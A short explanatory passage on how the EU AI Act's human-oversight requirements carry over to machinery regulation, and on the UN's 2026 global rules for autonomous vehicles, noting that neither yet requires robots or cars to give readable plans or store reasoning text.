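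The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include transparency and human oversight, according to a European Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU. An amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed how these requirements apply to machinery by requiring the Commission to write corresponding rules into the Machinery Regulation. Those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission writes them, it is unclear whether human oversight of a robot will have to include a plan that people can read.

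A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, monitor their vehicles' performance on the road and fit a system that stores safety-relevant data. The article does not mention any requirement to explain a manoeuvre in words, or to store reasoning text with the images and random seed that an investigator would need.
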